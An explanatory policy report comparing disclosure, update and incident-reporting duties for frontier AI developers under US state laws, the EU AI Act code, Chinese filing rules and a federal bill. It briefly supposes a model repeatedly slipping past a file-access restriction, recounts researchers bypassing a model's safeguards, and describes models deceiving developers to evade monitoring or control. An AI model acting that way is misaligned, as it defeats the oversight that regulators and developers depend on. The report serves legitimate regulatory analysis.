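# Disclosure updates, accumulated omissions and review triggers in frontier AI licensing

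## What a licence is and why its holder must keep informing the regulator

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. Nuclear power stations, airlines and banks operate under licences, and the authority that grants a licence can attach conditions to it, suspend it or take it away. Registration is less demanding, because a firm only has to put its name and activity on an official record and can carry on without waiting for a decision. Both systems depend on filings, meaning any documents the law requires a developer to submit to a regulator or publish, because officials can register or license only what somebody has described to them.

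Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined them as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon. A regulator that licenses such a model examines and approves the system as its developer describes it. The system then changes, sometimes within weeks, and the developer usually knows first. Unless the developer has a duty to keep the regulator informed, the licence will soon rest on an outdated description of the system.

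### How an approved system goes stale

The approved baseline is the system, the safeguards and the facts that the filings described when the authority last granted or reviewed the licence. Such a description stays roughly accurate for decades for a bridge, but it goes out of date much faster for an AI model, because people use the model together with a lot of other software, and the developer can change nearly all of this product from its own servers.

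A model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. A developer can train it further and deploy the new version under the old product name. It can also change the model's behaviour without changing the numbers, by rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The filters around the model can change too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described its response when researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. A regulator that had approved Fable 5 on its release day would have had a wrong description of its defences three weeks later, even though the defences had improved.

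Tools also matter, since a model that can browse the web or run code poses different risks from one that only writes text. The amount of computing used for each answer matters too. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026) introduced a setting that gives the model more time to reason, and an "ultra" mode in which it hands parts of a job to subordinate agents. OpenAI found that all three GPT-5.6 models improved strongly on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, as they reasoned for longer. An evaluation at one setting can therefore understate what the model can do at a higher one.

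Some changes never reach the public. Developers use new models internally before release, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, called this internal deployment a much-cited blind spot in earlier governance proposals. The problem had become pressing by August 2026, after hacks involving an unreleased OpenAI model.

The baseline also has to include the safeguards and the class of people with access, because a model's name alone does not identify what the regulator has approved. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A baseline that listed only "the model" would omit the most important difference between the two.

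The risk can also change while the system stays the same. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that new information or new ways of enhancing a released model can alter its assessed risk, and that developers should then repeat the assessment and update the safeguards. Amazon's discovery was new information of this kind, and it came from another company's researchers. The developer usually learns of such changes first, but not always.

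### Updates, corrections and omissions

Under the duty to update, a developer must report when a statement in its filing was true when made but has stopped being true. For example, the filing might say that the model cannot reach the internet, and two months later the developer adds a browsing tool. Under the duty to correct, the developer must report that a statement was wrong or incomplete from the start. This would apply if the filing said that outside testers had examined the final version of the model, and an engineer later discovered that they had worked on an earlier one. Updates are a normal part of running a changing product, but corrections are more awkward because the regulator may already have made a decision based on the error.

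An omission is a fact that the developer should have filed but did not, or filed late. If staff learn in June that users can get round a filter by writing in another language, but the developer does not tell the regulator until September, that fact is an omission. A fact is material if it could change the regulator's decision or its view of the risk. For example, a bypass that gives users help with weapons is material, but a new head office address is not.

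Many facts fall somewhere between those two, and they add up. Judging several of them together instead of one at a time is called aggregation, and it covers three situations that are easy to confuse:

- **Unreported facts.** A developer leaves out one minor matter after another, and the regulator's picture drifts away from the truth without the regulator knowing.
- **Reported small changes.** A developer reports every adjustment faithfully, each too slight to need approval, until the sum of them is a system that nobody ever approved.
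- **Small incidents.** A model slips past a restriction on its file access five times in a month and does no harm on any occasion, but the repetition points to a fault in the safeguard.

Missing facts cast doubt on the developer's candour or competence. Accumulated changes do not raise that doubt, because an entirely honest company can produce them. The remedy is to compare the present system with the baseline. Recurring incidents are evidence about the system itself, regardless of who reported them or how promptly.

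### From a 2023 proposal to the aviation model

No US statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, but the idea has been discussed for some years. Anderljung and colleagues, who came from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of widely used models, and that models spread quickly. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for securing compliance, alongside a supervisory authority with power to punish. They would have applied it to deployment and only "potentially" to development. They warned against both overregulation and delay, and conceded that their definition of frontier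 AI was too imprecise for a regulation.

Their scheme separates information from permission, and state legislators have so far adopted mainly the information part. California, New York and Illinois passed transparency laws, and New York's requires large developers to file with the state. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported all three. He reasoned that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later.

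By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence was available. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation safety regulator. Models above a computing-power threshold would undergo mandatory third-party testing for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high standards, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and promptly report incidents in the four areas.

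This is closer to a veto than a permit, but the difference matters little for disclosure, because a government that can reverse a release needs to know what has happened since the release. Incident reporting is the only element Amodei lists that would regularly provide this information. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, so adding a browsing tool or a longer reasoning setting would not trigger one.

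### What happened in the United States in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had remarkable hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

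Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that the 30 days run until the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a term the order does not define, and that the order sets no date for release to anyone else. Press accounts often described the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a US government directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal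 Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Officials had used such letters before, mostly for semiconductor sales to China, but never so broadly.

The cause was the Amazon report, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about how material it was. Anthropic tested the technique and found that less capable models already on the market could identify the same software flaws. It regarded the bypass as minor, while the government thought it serious enough to stop access. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats a Politico quotation in which a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort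 after begging them for hours to work with us." The two sides had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a bypass by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it covers, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily people can find it.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. It told Anthropic in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that a license was "no longer required" to export the models. The Atlantic Council reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the same letter that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly committed to notifying officials of significant bypasses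 and sharing the new safeguards it builds in response. These commitments are effectively continuing disclosure duties, and they came out of a private negotiation.

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released a preview to around 20 partners on 26 June, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but wrote in the same announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model generally on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

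The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and kept it private. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and in September received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

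On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a second voluntary instrument, a White House accord. They promised internal controls, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) noted that the accord had no formal enforcement mechanism; Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December, officials and six of the companies set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026): an external auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aimed for a first board review of compliance on that same day in January. Under the accord, the audit reports go to the company's own board, whereas a licensing regime would send them, or at least their findings, to a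 regulator.

### Licensing in practice, or a voluntary review

Several commentators hold that the United States now licenses frontier models, whatever the order's text says. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this as early as June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the case most fully. On this view, the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created it, because the government has decided what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. OpenAI agreed to a "request" two weeks after the government took a competitor's product off the market. Lutnick's own words help the argument. In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), he wrote that his office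 had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

The government says participation is voluntary, and the formal documents support this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also interpreted the order as stopping short of licensing. Just Security added that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

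Both accounts are partly right. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence in the strict sense, but it was an export licence, and it affected American users only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. OpenAI's restriction was based on a request. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a standing system, though they are probably enough to influence any company planning its next release. The arrangement plainly lacks the paperwork of a licence: a public application, published criteria and a record of what the government approved.

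### What secrecy does to disclosure

The missing record matters because a developer can keep a filing current only if it knows which facts the government relied on and which changes would matter to it. People briefed on the framework told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that neither phrase is clearly defined. Officials from various agencies carry out the review and no single office is in charge, so a developer with something to report may not know whom to tell. The published accounts mention no duty to report changes after the 30 days.

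The largest companies are better placed than this suggests, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft and can call the people who wrote it. Firms that weren't consulted lack that access. Semafor predicted that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, and Nolan found that even companies working with open models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit them. The public is even worse off, since people can't identify an omission without knowing what the developer should have filed. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public, where people can question it.

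It is reasonable to keep part of this secret, because a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to pass, and a detailed account of dangerous cyber capabilities might help attackers. But the government can keep the test secret and still make public who must take it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, observed that export rules have for decades contained public thresholds, such as encryption key lengths and computer hardware performance figures, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposed the same division for AI, with a public screen based on computing power or capability. A developer could use such a screen to determine whether the framework covers its model. To know what it must keep current afterwards, the developer would also need a written list of the facts on which the government relied, which it could receive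 in confidence.

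## What frontier AI developers must already file and update

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that names the documents a frontier AI developer must publish or file and sets dates for replacing them. No US law yet gives a developer a written list of the facts on which the government relied. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Long passages of the three laws are identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats them as versions of one template.

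The definitions are nearly identical too. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training one. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The filings mostly don't cover other harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

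### California: a report for each release

A large frontier developer in California must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply when those thresholds are reached, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material modification, it must publish the new version with a justification.

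The 30-day period starts when a developer changes its framework, which is a document about procedures. If a developer weakens a filter on one model but keeps its procedures the same, it may be violating its framework, but it has not modified the framework and has nothing new to publish.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an existing one, before or when it deploys the model. The basic report gives only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in the system card, the technical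 document that leading companies already publish with a new model.

"Deploy" here covers making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A release to a few chosen customers therefore seems to count, so Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 to security partners would fall under the same duty as the public release of Fable 5.

SB 53 does not require a developer to revise a transparency report after publishing it. The next report is due when the developer deploys a substantially modified version, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides what is substantial. Suppose a company reports in March that its model cannot reach the internet, then adds a browsing tool in May. If new tools count as substantial modifications under the framework, the company must publish a new report by the day the tool goes live. Otherwise, it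 can leave the outdated March report on its website for as long as the model is on sale.

A model used only internally gets no transparency report, because the company has not deployed it. Instead, SB 53 requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer that made no assessment in a given period has nothing to summarise, and the law does not specify whether it must report that. Still, this is California's only regular filing that covers internal use, which Nolan called a blind spot.

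A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of the office.

The definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than the name suggests. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. A developer must report an event before anybody has been hurt only if a model deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an attacker copied the weights of a leading model but had not yet used them, the developer would have nothing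 to report under this definition. Amazon's discovery of a way past Fable 5's safeguards would not have qualified either, although it led to the June shutdown.

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", so amending is optional. A company that blamed the wrong safeguard in its first report appears free to leave the error uncorrected.

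The ban on false statements does little to fill that gap. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer also must not make one about its compliance with its framework. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If such a statement later turns out to be wrong, SB 53 does not expressly require the developer to correct it.

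### New York: a bar on operating without a current statement

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the New York State Senate's text, has the same core requirements as California's law: a framework reviewed every year, a 30-day deadline for material modifications, and a report for each new or substantially modified model. Confidential filings go to a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A few of New York's terms are stricter. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California uses the word "approaches". A developer that wants a different timetable for its quarterly summaries needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give notice.

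Comparisons between the states should use this amended text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists New York's threshold as 100 casualties and its cost test as more than $100 million in computing costs, but those figures come from the 2025 version of the act. The amended text sets the threshold at 50 people and has no cost test.

A New York developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The statute joins these starting points with "or" and doesn't specify which prevails. A cautious company will start counting when its engineers see the evidence, but a company under pressure could argue that the 72 hours began only when an internal committee reached its conclusion, perhaps weeks later.

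Section 1428 adds a filing that California does not require. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model's ownership changes or the information in the statement materially changes.

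This works much like a licence. It prohibits training as well as release until the company has filed and paid, and the permission lapses if the filing goes out of date. But section 1428 gives the office no power to examine the model and refuse permission. A company that pays and files a complete and truthful statement may operate, so the system is a compulsory registration.

The contents confirm this. The statement must give:

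- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and each of its offices in New York;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds 5% or more, or held that much in the past five years, and for a public company means holders of 50% or more;
- three people for officials to contact.

None of these items describes a model, a safeguard or a test result, and "material" in section 1428 means material to a description of the company. A company could therefore have to renew its statement after moving its head office or closing a funding round that takes a new investor past 5%, but not after discovering that users can get weapons instructions out of its model.

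The text also doesn't specify how many days the company has to renew its statement after a material change. Since the company may not operate without a current statement, the safe reading is that it should file the new one by the day of the change.

Under Section 1428, a company can face a daily penalty for as long as it "fails to correct false information" in its statement. The safety filings carry no consequence for leaving an error uncorrected. New York thus comes close to imposing a duty to correct, but only for names, addresses, owners and contacts.

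The office could narrow the gap without new legislation. It prescribes the form of the statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 lets it consider further reporting requirements, including providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. A rule that added current model versions and their safeguards to the statement would turn a company register into something like an approved baseline. It is uncertain whether a court would accept so large an addition, because the legislature itself listed the statement's contents, and every item is administrative.

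### Illinois: the same statement every year

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2027, it requires nearly the same disclosure statement as New York's law, but developers must renew it every year. As in New York, they must renew it sooner if ownership is transferred or there is a material change. They file the statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

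In Illinois, the 72 hours for reporting an incident start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois omits New York's alternative starting point, the developer's own determination that an incident has occurred, so there is no dispute over which one governs. Levi and colleagues treat the two states' periods as equal, which is correct for their length but overlooks their different starting points. Illinois developers must send the report to both the agency and the state's attorney general.

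In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework begins only on 1 January 2028, as does a yearly outside audit that neither California nor New York requires. The paragraph on transparency reports has no date of its own, so it seems to apply from the start of 2027. During 2027, a large developer would therefore have to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework before the state requires it to have one. In practice, companies that already follow California's law can use the framework they publish there.

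Illinois also wants the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could matter a good deal for updating. If each report follows a fixed structure, a regulator's software can compare the March and May versions and list what the developer changed, including changes that a state official reading two long PDF system cards would probably miss.

In all three states, a developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Officials do not automatically receive that text, so they begin with the public versions of the framework and the transparency report.

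### The European Union: when the reasons no longer hold

The EU's rules start at a lower threshold and require much more updating. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Systemic risk means a risk from the most capable models that could spread across the EU market. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces that part of the code, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

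A company's first filing is a notification, which Article 52 of the act requires within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of the company knowing that it will. The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, says the duty arises when a provider knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, so the notification can come well before release. Providers of general-purpose models, including less powerful ones, must also draw up technical documentation. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* includes the commitment to keep this documentation up to date.

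Most of the detail is in this Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and most of the companies concerned have signed. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

A signatory must adopt a safety and security framework, the counterpart of the American frontier AI framework. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Every later version needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the company changed the text. Under Measure 1.3 of the code, the company must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework or the company's adherence to it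 has been materially undermined. The AI Office should receive each new version within five business days.

The same document can largely serve for California's SB 53. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53.

The more important filing is the Model Report, in which the company describes a model to the AI Office, assesses its risks and explains why it considers them acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and submit the full one up to 15 business days after the deadline.

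Measure 7.6 governs updates. The company must revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The code gives examples:

- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have materially changed what the model can do;
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
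- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new findings suggest that the original tests were misleading or the assessment materially inaccurate.

These examples cover almost every way an approved system can become outdated. They cover the browsing tool and the longer reasoning setting that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. A newly discovered bypass could also qualify if it showed that the safeguards in the company's justification were much weaker than the company had thought. The last example also applies to statements that were wrong from the start, so Measure 7.6 requires companies to correct their statements as well as update them.

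The deadline depends on what prompts the update. If the company decides to change the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed version. If something else prompts the update, the company has a "reasonable amount of time", with no fixed limit. Once it has confirmed the update, it again has five business days to give the AI Office access.

A company must also send an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, even if no single event has required one. The code excuses the company if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the range within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model that has already gone through the process. The code links the six-month report to a full new risk assessment, although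 the company need not repeat parts that are still appropriate. This rule matters most for developers that make many small changes, because even thirty adjustments that did not individually undermine the justification will go into a new assessment within six months.

In between, signatories must run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in the framework. The code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power per answer or the model's affordances (its tools and permissions). With sensible trigger points, a company would learn when a Model Report needs revising. Without them, it might have no grounds to believe that anything had changed, because it had not checked.

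### How the incident deadlines differ in practice

The EU code sets deadlines for reporting incidents according to the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the report should cover the timeline, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. The signatory must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

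Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer with customers in all these places learns that it lost control of a model and that somebody died as a result. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due on 4 March, its report to the AI Office on 11 March and its report to California on 16 March. If lives are still in danger, each of the three states also requires it to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. In April, its engineers discover that they misidentified the cause. The AI Office will learn this from the next four-weekly update, but the three states will learn it only if the developer chooses to amend its reports.

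Signatories to the EU code have to track and document relevant information before an incident, as well as file reports after one. The stated reason is that this information is often scattered across a company, and staff or routine processes may have overwritten or lost it by the time anyone notices a problem. Signatories also recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies a little less reluctant to file early, incomplete reports.

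### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce the EU's duties on developers during their first year. The AI Office received information from companies and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model recalled.

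Two weeks earlier, the European Commission had adopted the procedural rules for using some of these powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission's evaluators ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, including model weights and source code. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, where there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

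Under Article 6 of the regulation, the Commission closes a case when it investigates a company and finds no grounds for a decision against it. It can reopen the case if the decision to close it rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the systemic risks from the model have changed significantly. These grounds parallel the duties to correct and update filings. Article 6 sets no deadline for the company to report errors or changes, but the possibility of reopening gives it a strong reason to do so.

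### China: ten working days for any change

China's filing system is older and is based instead on a service's ability to shape public opinion or mobilise the public. The Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, in force since March 2022, require providers of such services to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information the provider will make public. In August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services extended these procedures to chatbots and similar products with the same kind of influence, and also required a security assessment.

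In practice, companies make the generative AI filing before public launch, and officials examine the service before they accept it. Companies submit material on their training data, lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions. A company that fails the examination can't launch, so the Chinese system, though formally a filing, is closer to a licence than anything in the three American states. Most of what officials examine concerns content that the state considers harmful or illegal, rather than catastrophic risk as the American laws define it.

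Under Article 24 of the 2022 provisions, a provider has 10 working days to file any change to its filed information, and 20 working days to cancel the filing if it ends the service. The article has no materiality test, which makes the duty easy to understand because a compliance officer only has to compare the product with the form. For the same reason, the article does not require a new filing when a new danger arises that the form does not cover.

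### The FRONTIER Act: the same statement at federal level

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring much of the state template into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9925. The bill is a proposal and is not binding. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

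The bill uses the term "large frontier developer" for a different group of companies. They must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A young laboratory that spends heavily on computing but has few customers could therefore be subject to the federal duties but not the heavier state ones. The bill also defines a class of very large frontier developers, which must have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

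Starting one year after enactment, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would list the developer's identity, addresses, owners and three contacts, almost exactly as New York's does. The developer would have to renew it every year, or "not later than the date of" a transfer of ownership or a material change. That phrase sets the deadline that New York and Illinois left out. Like the statements in those states, this one would include no information about the model.

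The safety filings also follow the state pattern, with a yearly review of the framework, 30 days to publish a justification for a material modification, summaries on internal use every three months and incident reports within 72 hours. Several differences would give officials a fuller picture:

- **Incidents.** Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody had been hurt.
- **Redactions.** A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.
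- **Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer, not only a large one, would have to include its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.
- **Confidential releases.** A developer could delay publishing a report for security reasons if it gave the report to the Under Secretary by the time of the release.

The bill's rules on false statements are weaker than those in the state laws. Its general ban covers only transparency reports, and only inaccuracies the developer knows about.

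The bill also contains the nearest American equivalent of Measure 7.6. Very large developers would have to retain an independent verifier, which must report to the Under Secretary within seven days of determining that certain earlier statements by the developer are no longer accurate or are materially misleading. The developer would then have 21 days from receiving that report to send the government its response. The duty to update would fall on the verifier, and the engineers who changed the model would have no matching deadline, even if they knew the same day that the old statement was wrong.

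### The duties side by side

| Regime | Main filings and recipients | Regular review | Update after a change | First incident report | Later facts about an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Framework and model reports on the developer's website; internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Framework yearly; summaries every 3 months | Modified framework within 30 days; new report by the release of a substantially modified model | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional |
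| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, with summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services; disclosure statement to the same office | As in California; statement every 2 years | As in California; new statement on transfer of ownership or material change, with no number of days | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework from 2028) | As in New York, with confidential filings to the emergency management agency | As in California; statement yearly | As in New York | 72 hours, to the agency and the attorney general; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional |
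| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since 2 August 2026; code voluntary) | Notification to the Commission; framework and Model Reports to the AI Office | Framework every 12 months; Model Report every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Before release if the company chose the change; otherwise within a reasonable time | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Update every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
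| China, algorithm and generative AI filings (in force) | Algorithm filing and security assessment to the internet regulator | No fixed interval in the filing provisions | 10 working days after any change to filed information | Outside the filing provisions | Outside the filing provisions |
| US, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework and model reports on the developer's website; summaries and disclosure statement to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Framework and statement yearly; summaries every 3 months | Justification for a modified framework within 30 days; new report by the release of a substantially modified model; new statement by the date of the change | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Amendment "as necessary" |

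## How to write a duty to update

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it has no general duty to keep its safety filings true. Drafters who want to add such a duty can borrow from regulators that have used one for decades. US telecommunications applicants must amend an application that has gone out of date. Nuclear operators have two working days to report significant safety information, and British financial firms must tell their regulator whatever it would reasonably expect to know. The best-known US securities rule against misleading investors would be a poor model, because it covers what a company says but not most of its silence. Differences of a few phrases can determine whether a developer must report a fact on the day an engineer finds it, three weeks later, or not at all.

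### Half-truths and silence

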